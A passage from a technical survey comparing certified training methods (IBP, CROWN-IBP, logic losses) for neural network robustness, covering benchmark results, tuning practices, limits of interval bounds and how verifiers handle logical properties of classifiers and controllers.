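Nearly all published results for IBP and CROWN-IBP concern local robustness of image classifiers and consist of clean and certified accuracy. On MNIST, networks trained on bounds lose one or two points of clean accuracy, and a verifier proves robustness for well over 90% of the test images even at ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, they lose 12 to 42 points, and a verifier proves robustness for 28% to 61% of the test images.

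### The first results

In 2018 Gowal and colleagues trained a network with five convolutional layers, much larger than any other verified model at the time. A year later Zhang and colleagues trained the same architecture with CROWN-IBP. Each pair of numbers below gives clean accuracy first and certified accuracy second.

| Data set | ε | Ordinary training, clean | IBP (2018) | CROWN-IBP (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
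| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.4% | 98.9% / 97.8% | 98.8% / 97.8% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.4% | 98.3% / 92.0% | 98.2% / 93.0% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 99.4% | 98.3% / 85.1% | 97.8% / 87.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.3% | 70.2% / 50.0% | 71.5% / 54.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 83.3% | 49.5% / 32.0% | 46.0% / 33.1% |

The two certified figures in each row come from different verifiers. Gowal and colleagues used an exact solver, while Zhang and colleagues used only the bounds, which can fail to certify images that are robust. The table may therefore understate CROWN-IBP's lead.

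The IBP figure for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 also needs a correction. Zhang and colleagues learned from Gowal's team that reaching it required an additional loss on attacked inputs, and that certified accuracy without this loss was 27.1%. The best IBP network they trained themselves reached 29.2%, so CROWN-IBP was ahead by about four points rather than one. They also doubled the radius to 16/255, where nobody had published a certified result for CIFAR-10. At that radius, CROWN-IBP reached 23.2% certified accuracy and 33.9% clean accuracy.

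The method performed poorly with many classes. Gowal and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with ε = 1/255. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. Clean accuracy fell from 51.2% with ordinary training to 16.0%, and IBP certified 6.1% of the images.

Even in these early MNIST results, certified accuracy is far higher than with logic losses. At ε = 0.2, the IBP network had a clean accuracy of 98.3% and a certified accuracy of 95.5%, compared with 96.1% and 46.0% for the networks trained with Quantitative Linear Logic. But the IBP network was much larger, and its verifier had ten minutes per image instead of 30 seconds, so the gap isn't due to the losses alone.

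### A search over the whole trade-off

Every certified training method has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. If one method's published network has higher clean accuracy and another's has higher certified accuracy, these figures alone don't show which method is better. Kaulen and colleagues therefore looked for each method's Pareto front, the set of networks that no other network beats on one measure without doing worse on the other.

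Each method had 300 trials on each benchmark, divided into three searches of 100. Each trial trained one network, and the settings for the next trial came from a statistical model of the earlier ones. The search could vary the weight κ of the ordinary loss, the lengths of the warm-up and ramp-up, the learning rate, the optimiser and the training radius, which could be up to twice the test radius. It ignored networks whose clean or certified accuracy was too low. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, for example, the minimums were 60% clean accuracy and 40% certified accuracy.

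The search estimated certified accuracy from quick bounds because running a full verifier on every trial would have taken too long. α,β-CROWN then verified only the networks on the resulting front, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image (300 for MNIST). All the main experiments used CNN7, a standard network in this field with five convolutional and two fully connected layers.

The table shows two networks from each front, one with higher clean accuracy and one with higher certified accuracy. The figures for ordinary training of CNN7 come from *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark that runs several certified training methods in one code base. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes.

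| Data set, ε | Ordinary, clean | IBP, favouring clean | IBP, favouring certified | CROWN-IBP, favouring clean | CROWN-IBP, favouring certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.5% | 98.6% / 93.9% | 98.5% / 94.0% | 98.0% / 93.2% | 97.9% / 93.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.3% | 75.3% / 54.3% | 69.2% / 56.0% | 79.5% / 54.1% | 76.3% / 60.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.3% | 62.2% / 28.3% | 51.0% / 35.4% | 61.4% / 28.7% | 49.7% / 34.8% |
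| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 48.0% | 34.2% / 20.8% | 31.9% / 21.8% | 32.4% / 20.7% | 30.8% / 22.2% |

CROWN-IBP is clearly better than IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where its network with the highest certified accuracy beats every IBP network in the table on both measures. In the other rows, the two methods' certified accuracies differ by at most about one percentage point.

The trade-off between clean and certified accuracy also differs between the rows. At 2/255, an IBP user can gain six points of clean accuracy while losing less than two points of certified accuracy. At 8/255, the user can gain 11 points of clean accuracy but loses seven points of certified accuracy.

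### Better settings for old methods

Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier researchers had tuned IBP and CROWN-IBP poorly. They report the largest improvement for CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where clean accuracy was nearly six points higher than the best previously published. Compared with CTBENCH, clean accuracy rose from 67.6% to 77.7% at the same certified accuracy of 57.1%.

These networks differ in more than tuning. CTBENCH used the loss-fusion shortcut, which the 2026 study dropped on CIFAR-10, and the best earlier clean accuracy, 71.5%, came from a different architecture. The code base doesn't seem to matter much, since Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with published settings in their own library and got similar results for most of them.

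The gains for IBP were smaller. At 2/255 the new search matched CTBENCH's certified accuracy of 56.0% and raised clean accuracy from 67.5% to 69.2%. On MNIST the search did not improve on CTBENCH's results, and for CROWN-IBP it did slightly worse, with 97.9% clean and 93.3% certified accuracy against CTBENCH's 98.5% and 93.9%. The shorter time limit for MNIST could explain the lower certified accuracy but not the lower clean accuracy.

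Mao and colleagues built CTBENCH to correct poor tuning. They found that published settings often led to overfitting, which they reduced by penalising large weights. They also found errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation. In some programs, for example, the statistics that rescale each unit changed between the attack and the weight update, so one training step mixed two slightly different networks. But they tuned each method for certified accuracy alone, using a fixed grid of settings, and left out the gradual change in κ.

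These choices changed the gap between the two methods. In CTBENCH, IBP's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 2.7 points higher than CROWN-IBP's, but the 2026 search reduced this lead to 0.6 points. CROWN-IBP's lead shrank from 2.3 points to 0.4 on Tiny ImageNet but grew from 1.1 points to 5 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

### Little progress at the larger radius

At 8/255, IBP's certified accuracy has barely changed since 2021, when Shi and colleagues reported 35.0%. CTBENCH reported 35.3% and the 2026 search 35.4%. These differences are within the half point that Kaulen and colleagues treat as noise. Clean accuracy rose from 48.9% to 51.0%, or to 52.6% in a network with 35.1% certified accuracy.

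Newer methods that mix attacks with bounds have not improved much on this, and the best of them certified 35.7%. When Kaulen and colleagues combined the fronts of all the methods at 8/255, the networks with the highest clean accuracy came from IBP and CROWN-IBP. They recommend that future work focus on large radii. All the methods also had similar results on MNIST at ε = 0.3, where they suggest that IBP training has probably reached its limit.

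Different networks fail on many of the same images, which is consistent with such a limit. Mao and colleagues took MNIST networks trained at ε = 0.3 with six certified training methods and counted how many of the networks could be certified on each of the 10,000 test images. Each network failed on about 620 images. If the failures had been independent, there would have been almost no images on which all six networks failed, but there were 452. They infer that some images are intrinsically hard, and they found the same pattern with other data sets, architectures and verifiers. However, all six methods rely on interval bounds, so the images could be hard only for networks trained this way.

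### Choosing settings on the test images

The figures in both benchmarks are somewhat too high because researchers commonly choose their settings based on test results. Kaulen and colleagues call this practice clearly problematic, but they followed it in their main experiments to make their results comparable with earlier ones.

Measured accuracy depends partly on chance, so the highest of many scores tends to overstate how good its settings are. If 100 settings were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of half a point, the best score would be about 1.25 points too high on average. This excess would disappear if a new network were trained with the same settings and tested on new images.

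To avoid this, researchers can choose the settings on a validation set, which is made of images used for neither training nor the final test. Kaulen and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 searches with a validation set made from 20% of the training images. At 2/255, the networks chosen this way were worse than those chosen on the test images along the whole front, for every method. At 8/255, they were worse almost everywhere. Kaulen and colleagues plot these results and conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well the methods work on new data. Part of the drop may instead come from training on a fifth fewer images.

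The search trained each setting only once, so a lucky run could put a mediocre setting on the front. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the chosen settings with three random seeds and averaged the results, some settings were worse than others on both measures and no longer belonged on the front.

### What a proof costs

Making a network robust lowers its clean accuracy, and making that robustness provable by IBP lowers it further. Comparing IBP with PGD training, which uses attacked inputs but no bounds, gives a rough estimate of each loss. Mao and colleagues trained CNN7 on CIFAR-10 both ways and tested the networks with attacks they considered about equally strong.

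| Training | ε | Clean accuracy | Correct under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 67.5% | 56.1% | 56.0% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 78.7% | 35.9% | about 0% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 48.5% | 35.5% | 35.3% |

At 8/255, the PGD-trained and IBP-trained networks withstood attacks almost equally often, but PGD training lowered clean accuracy by about 13 points compared with ordinary training, while IBP lowered it by about 43. About 30 points of IBP's loss therefore weren't needed for this level of resistance to attacks. In exchange for that extra loss, the user gets a proof of robustness.

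At 2/255 the IBP network's accuracy under attack was also 16 points lower. Training on bounds therefore reduced both clean accuracy and robustness at 2/255, but mainly clean accuracy at 8/255. Certified accuracy at 8/255 is low partly because CNN7 is hard to make robust at that radius with any of the methods tested. A stronger form of adversarial training reached only 42.5% accuracy under attack.

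The "about 0%" for PGD training rests on little evidence. The verifier could not certify any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds, and Mao and colleagues tested no more. Even if it could certify 20% of all the images, it would fail on ten in a row about one time in nine.

For the IBP networks, the share of images that withstand attack and the share that the verifier certifies differ by at most 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.5 points on MNIST at ε = 0.3. For the MNIST networks trained with Quantitative Linear Logic, the two shares differ by more than 20 points.

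One reason for the close agreement is that IBP training leaves fewer ReLUs that could be either active or inactive, so the verifier has fewer cases to check. Mao and colleagues estimated the number of these ReLUs by sampling 50 points around each image and counting the ReLUs that changed state. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the share for the IBP network was about a third of that for the network trained with the stronger form of adversarial training. In the 2026 study, α,β-CROWN took an average of seven seconds per image for the IBP networks on the 2/255 front and 27 seconds for the CROWN-IBP networks.

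### Why accuracy falls

The usual explanation for the lost accuracy is over-regularisation. IBP's bounds are loose, so the certified loss penalises even weights that don't harm robustness, and training steers the network away from functions that would have been robust.

Suppose two hidden units compute

h₁ = a·x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = a·x₁ − x₂,

both are always active, and the network has two outputs,

y₁ = h₁ − h₂ = 2x₂ and y₂ = h₁ + h₂ = 2a·x₁.

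The weight a has no effect on y₁, because it cancels. If each input can move by ε, y₁ can move by 2ε. IBP takes absolute values before it combines the hidden units, so it gives y₁ a radius of 2(|a| + 1)ε, which is 8ε when a = 3. Gradient descent shrinks a to narrow this interval. This doesn't change the true robustness of y₁, but it makes y₂ less sensitive to x₁, and the network may need that sensitivity to classify correctly.

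The problem is easy to avoid in this small network. If one hidden unit passes on x₁ and the other x₂, both outputs stay the same and the IBP bounds are exact. Separating the inputs like this is much harder in a large network, where many outputs and later layers share the same hidden units. Allowing no negative weights is one general way to get exact bounds, but Mao and colleagues note in their 2023 study of tightness that this greatly reduces what a network can express.

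If over-regularisation is the cause, weaker regularisation should produce better networks. The CTBENCH study tested this by measuring the tightness of IBP's bounds on networks trained with several certified methods, since tighter bounds indicate stronger regularisation. At the small radii (0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10), certified accuracy always rose as tightness fell, and the best networks had a tightness close to zero. At the large radii (0.3 and 8/255), there was no clear relationship, and networks with similar tightness differed considerably in certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues conclude that carelessly weakening the regularisation can do damage at large radii. Over-regularisation therefore explains the low certified accuracy at small radii well, but explains the stagnation at 8/255 less well.

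### What interval bounds can never prove

Some of IBP's imprecision would remain even with perfect training. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that if any ReLU network gives the same output at several different inputs, the smallest box containing those inputs has a smaller box strictly inside it for which IBP's output interval still includes the shared output. This holds even if the network cannot produce that output anywhere in the smaller box.

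The function ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for example, equals 1 at both −1 and 1. Between −0.6 and 0.6 it never exceeds 0.6, but IBP's upper bound is 1.2, so IBP cannot rule out an output of 1. Another network might compute the same function with better bounds, but by the theorem it would have the same problem on some other interval between −1 and 1.

This limits what IBP can prove about classifiers. Suppose the points −1 and 1 belong to class A and the point 0 to class B, and let f be the score for A minus the score for B. A network that classifies all three correctly has a positive f at −1 and 1 and a negative f at 0. If f has the same value at −1 and 1, there is an interval strictly between them on which IBP cannot exclude that value. (If the values differ, f must take the lower one again somewhere between 0 and the point with the higher one, and the same argument applies.) Whatever the network's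 weights or size, IBP therefore can't prove that the network chooses B throughout this interval, even though the interval contains neither of the A points.

The theorem is compatible with the 2020 result by Baader and colleagues that some network always has nearly exact bounds. Such a network can confine the problem to intervals that almost reach the outer points, but can't eliminate it. The limit thus affects properties that leave almost no room between the classes. The size of the network and what gradient descent can find are more likely reasons why networks lose 40 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, which the limit doesn't explain.

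### Whether tighter bounds would help

In the MNIST experiment by Jovanović and colleagues at ε = 0.3, tighter bounds mostly produced worse networks, even though they should reduce over-regularisation. The results for small radii are different. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues found IBP inferior to an older method based on linear bounds on only one benchmark, CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the older method certified 53.9% of the images and IBP certified 50.0%. Likewise, the 2026 search favoured a high final β for CROWN-IBP at 2/255 but not at 8/255.

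*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) agrees that tight bounds fail because the loss jumps and changes unevenly as the weights change. To fix this, it smooths the loss by replacing its value at the current weights with its average over small random changes to those weights.

The earlier example of a jump, f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x + b) for x between −1 and 1, shows why this could work. CROWN-IBP's upper bound is 2 when b is slightly negative and 1 − b when b is slightly positive. If b varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average bound is about 1.83 when the mean of b is −0.1 and 1.46 when the mean is 0. Averaging replaces the jump with a slope that leads toward smaller upper bounds.

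Mao and colleagues discuss work on smoothing in the CTBENCH study and still call IBP the most effective choice for training.

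## Which properties can each method express?

Nearly all results for IBP and CROWN-IBP concern local robustness, whereas researchers have applied logic losses to group rules, "if-then" rules and controllers. This difference comes partly from the methods and partly from what researchers chose to try. A property can be easy to write down but hard to train on, or suitable for training but too hard for the available verifier to check. The table therefore lists training and checking separately.

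| Property | Logic loss | Certified training | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true class outscores every other class in an ε-ball | trained | trained, the standard case | Marabou and α,β-CROWN can check it |
| "Clear of conflict" never has the highest score in a box of sensor readings | written as a loss, but not trained | outside the standard loss | both can check it |
| Each group of traffic signs has a combined probability of at most 2% or at least 98% | trained | outside the standard loss | too hard for Marabou in early 2025; α,β-CROWN has the necessary operations |
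| A drone pitches down when far above a slanted path | trained on boxes that only approximate the region | outside the standard loss | α,β-CROWN can check it as an "if-then" rule |
| No output moves by more than δ in an ε-ball | trained | possible with a different loss | possible if the original output is entered as a constant |
| A single perturbation cannot fool many images | possible by searching for a shared perturbation | trained approximately | special verifiers, a few images at a time |
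| A controller always brings a system back to its target | possible through a one-step condition | possible through a one-step condition | α,β-CROWN can check the condition |

### Input regions

Both methods work most easily with boxes, where each input has its own range, and many rules for controllers cover inputs of this kind. Flinkow and colleagues use an ACAS Xu rule as an example in their 2025 framework. It covers intruders at least 55,947.691 feet away that fly at no more than 60 feet per second, while the aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. The two angles keep their full ranges.

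Boxes suit language less well. A network usually receives a sentence as a list of numbers, and a small ball around that list may contain no other real sentence. The smallest convex shape around a set of sentences would fit more closely, but finding it takes a lot of computation.

Boxes also don't suit the gliding drone, whose intended path is y = −x, where x is its horizontal position and y its height in metres. A rule for positions far above the path might apply when y ≥ 2 − x, but a box needs constant limits. Flinkow and colleagues therefore replaced x in the limit with x₀, the horizontal position of a data point. For x₀ = 10, the rule applies when y ≥ −8. The formula doesn't limit x, so by the framework's convention x keeps its full range, 0.48 to 41.71. The box then includes x = 1, y = −8, which is seven metres below the path, and the rule, read literally, requires the drone to pitch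 down there as well.

Another of the drone rules, as printed, covers no inputs. It applies only when the forward speed is at most −0.3 metres per second, but the forward speed ranges from 0.97 to 3.49. Any network therefore satisfies it, and a verifier would prove it at once. The experiment must have used different limits, because the network trained only on data violated the rule at every random point.

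The restriction to boxes comes from the framework and does not apply to logic losses in general. PGD can search any region it can project a point onto, and projecting onto one side of a straight line is easy.

Linear bounds can make use of a constraint that links several inputs, such as x + y ≥ 1, but IBP cannot, because it starts from a separate interval for each input. Suppose x and y both lie between 0 and 1, with x + y ≥ 1, and CROWN gives a lower bound of x + y − 1 on the output. The minimum of this bound is −1 over the whole square but 0 over the half that satisfies the constraint, which proves that the output is never negative there. Linear programming can find this minimum for any region with flat sides.

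A verifier that accepts only boxes can still check other regions if the user moves the condition that defines the region into the formula. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for controllers. The drone rule would become "y < 2 − x, or the output is at least 0.187", checked over the full range of sensor readings. Outputs of 0.187 or more pitch the drone down. The condition can also describe a curved region or one defined by the output of another network, whereas the 2025 framework doesn't allow the trained network to appear in the description of the region.

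A logic loss could use the same rewritten rule. Training couldn't satisfy it by making the "if" part false, because that part depends on the drone's position, not the network's weights. But the search would waste some steps on positions outside the region, where the rule holds automatically.

### Output formulas

Standard certified training uses a single kind of formula, a conjunction that requires the true class to outscore every wrong class. Each comparison in it is linear, meaning that it compares a weighted sum of the outputs with a constant.

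Several properties from the experiments with logic losses have the same form. The threshold property is one linear comparison. The Fashion-MNIST rule about clothes and shoes keeps only the comparisons between the true class and the opposite group, so certified training could handle it by leaving the other classes out of the usual sum:

ln(1 + Σ exp(dᵢ)), summed over the classes i in the opposite group

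Here dᵢ is again the upper bound on class i's lead over the true class.

The collision-avoidance rule for distant, slow intruders is different. The highest score marks the worst advisory, and the rule says that "clear of conflict" must never be the worst:

clear < weak left, or clear < weak right, or clear < strong left, or clear < strong right

Cross-entropy would penalise every comparison that fails, even if another one holds. It would push the score for "clear of conflict" below the other four, making it the recommended advisory throughout the box, which is much more than the rule requires. The "or" of a differentiable logic avoids this problem. Flinkow and colleagues derived the formula but tested their framework on the drone instead, because the ACAS Xu training data are not public.

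For some verifiers, an "or" is easier to check than an "and". The collision rule is an "or" of four comparisons, so a counterexample must violate all four at once, and the verifier can search for one with a single query. Local robustness with ten classes is an "and" of nine comparisons, so a counterexample has to violate only one, and the verifier may need nine queries. α,β-CROWN also accepts mixtures of "and" and "or". Li and colleagues rewrite each mixture as several "or" formulas joined by "and", and the verifier must prove each one.

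The traffic-sign rule already has this form, with one "or" for each of six groups, but its comparisons involve probabilities. Let S be the sum of e^score over the signs in a group, and R the same sum over all other signs. The group's probability is S/(S + R). It is at most 2% or at least 98% exactly when

ln S − ln R ≤ −ln 49, or ln S − ln R ≥ ln 49,

where ln 49 is about 3.89. These comparisons aren't linear in the scores. Marabou, which Flinkow and colleagues used in their 2024 comparison, didn't support softmax, but α,β-CROWN can now bound exponentials, logarithms, sums and softmax itself, so a user could state the rule directly. IBP could bound it too, because S and R rise with every score they contain. Neither fact guarantees that the bounds would be tight enough for a proof.

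"If A, then B" is equivalent to "not A, or B", so a tool that handles "or" also handles implications. But training on sound bounds wouldn't stop a network from satisfying an implication by making A false.

### Comparing two outputs

Standard robustness requires each output to change by at most δ between x and any other input x′ in the ball around x. A counterexample involves two runs of the network, so standard robustness is a 2-safety property.

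In the 2024 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues wrote their specifications in Vehicle, which translates them into queries for Marabou. As of early 2025, these tools couldn't check such properties.

For a known image, the second run isn't necessary. Once x is fixed, f(x) is a list of known numbers, and the property becomes

f(x)ᵢ − δ ≤ f(x′)ᵢ ≤ f(x)ᵢ + δ for every output i.

With ten outputs, this is an "and" of 20 comparisons with constants. Only x′ varies, so bounds on f(x′) are enough. During training, f(x) changes with the weights, so the program must recompute it along with the bounds at each step.

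Softmax would still have been an obstacle for Marabou, because the experiment limited changes in probabilities. Sound bounds can handle it. Suppose a two-class network gives one class a lead of 3.5 at x, which corresponds to a probability of 97.1%, and the bounds show that the lead stays between 3 and 4 throughout the ball. The probability then stays between 95.3% and 98.2%, within two percentage points of its value at x, so the property holds for δ = 0.05.

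A Lipschitz rule allows a larger change in the output when the inputs are further apart:

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ L × (distance between x′ and x)

Flinkow and colleagues trained the drone's controller on this rule with L = 0.3. The share of test points without a known violation rose from 0% to 72% with DL2 and 94% with fuzzy logic, but no verifier checked the result.

A Lipschitz property limits the change in output to L times the distance between x and x′. It holds if the network's slope never exceeds L anywhere in the box, so a bound on the slope can prove it. Bounding f(x′) alone isn't enough, because the permitted change shrinks to zero as x′ approaches x, while a single upper bound on the actual change over the whole box stays above zero unless the output is constant. α,β-CROWN can bound slopes by treating the slope calculation as an extension of the network.

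Both runs are necessary when a rule covers every pair of nearby inputs in a box. Li and colleagues give the example of contraction, a property from control theory that requires any two nearby states to move closer together at each step. They treat the first state x and the difference d between the states as separate inputs, so the pairs again form a box.

IBP gives loose bounds on the difference between a network's outputs at two related inputs. Suppose a network returns its input unchanged, x lies between 0 and 1, and d lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The outputs for x + d and x differ by d, so by at most 0.1. IBP bounds each output separately, from −0.1 to 1.1 for the first and from 0 to 1 for the second, so its bounds on the difference are −1.1 and 1.1. With linear bounds, the two occurrences of x cancel, which gives the exact range of −0.1 to 0.1.

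### One perturbation for many images

*Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2024) presents a certified training method for attacks that add the same perturbation to many images. An attacker may have to reuse a perturbation because they can't compute a new one for each image. A sticker on a camera lens, for example, affects every image the camera takes.

The usual objective is the average of each image's worst loss. With a shared perturbation, the objective is the highest average loss that any single perturbation can cause, which is never higher than the usual objective and often lower. Suppose only two perturbations are possible, and one gives two images losses of 3 and 0, while the other gives them losses of 0 and 3. The usual objective is then 3, because each image's worst loss is 3, but the shared objective is 1.5, because each perturbation causes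 an average loss of 1.5.

For each batch, the method attacks every image separately. It then adds each perturbation to all the other images in the batch and computes the IBP loss on a small box around each result. It leaves out the image the perturbation was made for, because a perturbation that fools only that image is a weak shared attack. The number of boxes grows with the square of the batch size, and Xu and Singh tried batches of two to ten images.

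To measure certified accuracy, they took the test images five at a time. For each set, a verifier computed a lower limit on the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under the worst shared perturbation. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the averages were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, shared perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Class-wise universal adversarial training (searches for shared perturbations) | 94.9% | 1.5% |
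| IBP | 48.9% | 39.1% |
| SABR | 52.4% | 41.6% |
| Cross-input training | 63.1% | 39.9% |

The paper's introduction gives the last certified figure as 35.62%, but this is the clean accuracy in its Tiny ImageNet experiment, so it is probably a copying error.

Cross-input training mainly improves clean accuracy, by 14 points over IBP at this radius. When Xu and Singh also trained on each image's own perturbation, clean accuracy fell to 50.2% and certified accuracy barely changed, at 40.1%. At ε = 2/255, the method had higher clean accuracy than IBP (83.5% against 66.8%) and higher certified accuracy (67.0% against 59.4%).

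The small boxes cover only part of the set of harmful perturbations, so the training loss is not a sound bound. The proofs come from the verifier, and they do not cover attackers who can adapt the perturbation to each picture. Xu and Singh warn that users could gain a false sense of security where such attacks are feasible.

### Properties over time

A controller acts repeatedly, so its safety often depends on a sequence of decisions. Over a fixed number of steps, a formula with "always" joins the conditions for each step with "and", while one with "eventually" joins them with "or". A logic loss can therefore handle these formulas in principle, if the program chains a copy of the controller and the equations of motion for each step.

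The experiments described so far provide little evidence about how well this works for verified networks. Varnai and Dimarogonas tested their robot only in simulation. Each drone rule concerns a single decision, and the 2024 comparison mentions temporal logics only as future work. The 2026 type-theoretic foundation by Affeldt and colleagues includes STL but not its temporal operators, so their computer-checked results don't cover temporal formulas.

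A verifier can compute sound bounds on a system's state over many time steps. It starts from a box of possible states, computes a box that contains every possible next state, and repeats the calculation from there. The error can grow quickly. For example, if a system rotates its two-dimensional state by 45 degrees at each step, a square of possible states keeps its size, but the smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide. After ten steps, the bounds are 32 times too wide.

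Proofs of stability avoid this accumulation by checking a condition on one step. They use a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. If V falls by at least a fixed fraction κ of its current value at every step, the system approaches the target. With κ = 0.1, for example, V is at most 35% of its original value after ten steps.

The condition usually holds only near the target, so Li and colleagues restrict it to states where V is below a limit ρ. For every state x in a box, with next state x⁺, the verifier must prove:

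(V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x⁺ is in the box), or V(x) ≥ ρ

A system that starts in the box with V below ρ can then never leave, and V keeps falling. The proof holds for unlimited time, although the formula covers only one step. Li and colleagues also describe training controllers on bounds computed from such conditions, so certified training isn't limited to comparisons between classes.

### "For every" and "there exists"

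All these properties contain the phrase "for every input", but most differentiable logics don't translate it into the loss. DL2 handles it through the search instead. Affeldt and colleagues omitted quantifiers, the logical terms for "for every" and "there exists", from their foundation to keep its language simple, although an earlier version of the language had them.

Fuzzy logics can treat "for every" as a repeated "and" over a finite list of points. The truth value of the whole statement then depends heavily on the logic. If the formula has a truth value of 0.99 at each of 100 points, the statement's value is 0.99 in Gödel logic, about 0.37 in product logic and 0 in Łukasiewicz logic. Even a high value doesn't guarantee that the formula holds at points between those on the list.

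The property "for every state, there exists a safe action" is harder to handle with a search-based loss. The search for the worst state tends to make the loss too low, while the search for the best action tends to make it too high, so the computed loss can be above or below the true value. A positive loss no longer proves that the property fails, because the search may have missed a safe action.

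Li and colleagues show how to remove "there exists" from the condition for a control barrier function. Such a function identifies a set of safe states, and for each of these states some permitted action must keep the system inside the set. If the safety condition is linear in the action and the permitted actions form a shape with flat sides, there is always a best action at a corner. The verifier then only has to prove that, for each state, at least one corner satisfies the safety condition. With a single control between −5 and 5, "there exists an action that satisfies the condition" becomes "−5 or 5 satisfies the condition".

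This depends on the special structure of the problem. Flinkow and colleagues leave open exactly which first-order formulas correspond to their form of training objective.

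## Can training bound a whole logical formula?

Standard certified training bounds one kind of formula, in which the true class outscores every other class. A differentiable logic translates a property into arithmetic, which adds a few more operations after the network's last layer. Sound bounds can pass through these operations as they pass through the layers. The resulting loss covers the formulas of the differentiable logic and, with a suitable logic, a loss of zero proves the property for the whole region.

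### Bounds through the connectives

IBP or CROWN-IBP first computes an upper bound on how much each comparison in the formula can be violated anywhere in the region. The logic then combines these bounds as if they were the violations at a single input.

The head-on property of ACAS Xu, for example, requires at least one of the four turning advisories to score lower than "clear of conflict". Suppose the bounds show that, over the whole box, the turning advisories' scores exceed that of "clear of conflict" by at most 2, 0.5, 0.3 and 1. DL2 multiplies the losses for the parts of an "or", so its loss is at most 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 everywhere in the box, which doesn't prove the property. If training lowers the third bound to −0.1, that comparison's loss becomes 0, so the product is also 0 and the property holds throughout the box.

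This substitution is sound because each violation is at most its bound at every input, and DL2's sums and products never fall when one of their parts rises. The minimum and maximum also have this property, as do the smooth "and" and "or" in Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL). The "and" that Varnai and Dimarogonas proposed for signal temporal logic doesn't, because its violation can rise when one of the conditions improves, so putting upper bounds into that formula doesn't always give an upper bound on the whole.

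In a signed logic, the value of "not A" is minus the value of A, so the upper bound on "not A" comes from the lower bound on A. If A lies between −2 and 3, "not A" lies between −3 and 2. For the same reason, computing an upper bound on an implication requires a lower bound on its "if" part. A program can carry both bounds through the formula, which amounts to interval bound propagation applied to the logic. DL2 needs only upper bounds on its losses because it removes every "not" before computing them.

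The library auto_LiRPA, which the verifier α,β-CROWN uses, automatically computes these bounds for any function built from operations it supports. Li and colleagues list multiplication, exponentials, logarithms, maximum and minimum among those operations, which is enough for DL2 and QLL. The library stores a linear lower and upper bound for each operation and combines them backwards from the output, as CROWN does for ReLUs. One pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. The bounds are differentiable, so training can lower them.

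### Why "or" is harder than "and"

If the loss translates "and" as a maximum, combining the bounds adds no error. The maximum of two violations, taken over all inputs, equals the larger of their separate maximums, even if these occur at different inputs. DL2 adds the violations instead, and the sum of their bounds can overstate the highest possible total, because the two violations may never be large at the same input. But this error never prevents a proof, because the sum is zero exactly when both bounds are zero.

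An "or" requires each input to satisfy at least one alternative, but different inputs can satisfy different ones. Bounding the alternatives separately can prove the "or" only if a single alternative holds at every input.

Suppose a network computes y = x for x between −1 and 1, and the property is "y ≤ 0.1 or y ≥ −0.1". Every number satisfies at least one of the two comparisons, so the property always holds. But the first comparison fails by 0.9 at x = 1, and the second by 0.9 at x = −1. Multiplying these two values gives an upper bound of 0.81 on the DL2 loss, although the true loss is zero at every input. Tighter bounds on the network would not help, because both values of 0.9 are exact.

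Training on this bound would damage the network. If the network computes y = wx and w is the only trainable weight, the bound is (w − 0.1)² for any w above 0.1. Gradient descent would lower w from 1 to 0.1, shrinking the output to a tenth of its size even though the property already held.

The head-on property could fail in the same way. Its box includes intruders slightly left and right of straight ahead. A good network might favour a right turn for intruders on the left and a left turn for those on the right, with no single turning advisory scoring below "clear of conflict" throughout the box.

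Splitting the region at 0 solves the problem. Between −1 and 0, y never exceeds 0.1, so the first comparison holds. Between 0 and 1, the second holds, so the product is zero in both pieces. A piece can fail only if it extends both below −0.1 and above 0.1, so any division into pieces at most 0.2 wide also works. The less the alternatives overlap, the smaller the pieces near the crossover must be. For "y ≤ 0 or y ≥ 0", the proof succeeds only if there is a cut at exactly 0.

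Linear bounds can sometimes prove an "or" without splitting. In a signed logic where negative values mean true, the two comparisons have the values x − 0.1 and −x − 0.1, and an "or" can take the smaller. The smaller value is never more than their average, which is −0.1 because x cancels, so the property holds everywhere. If the values are linear in the input, the minimax theorem guarantees that some weighted average gives the exact worst case over a box. The values usually aren't linear for a real network, so the bound may still be too loose.

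DL2's cut-off at zero makes this harder. CROWN's linear upper bounds for the two clipped violations are 0.45(1 + x) and 0.45(1 − x), which add up to 0.9, so the violations sum to at most 0.9. Each violation is also at most 0.9, so their product is at most 0.45 times their sum, and therefore at most 0.405.

| Calculation | Upper bound | Proves the property? |
|---|---|---|
| DL2 with separate bounds | 0.81 | no |
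| DL2 with linear bounds through the product | 0.405 | no |
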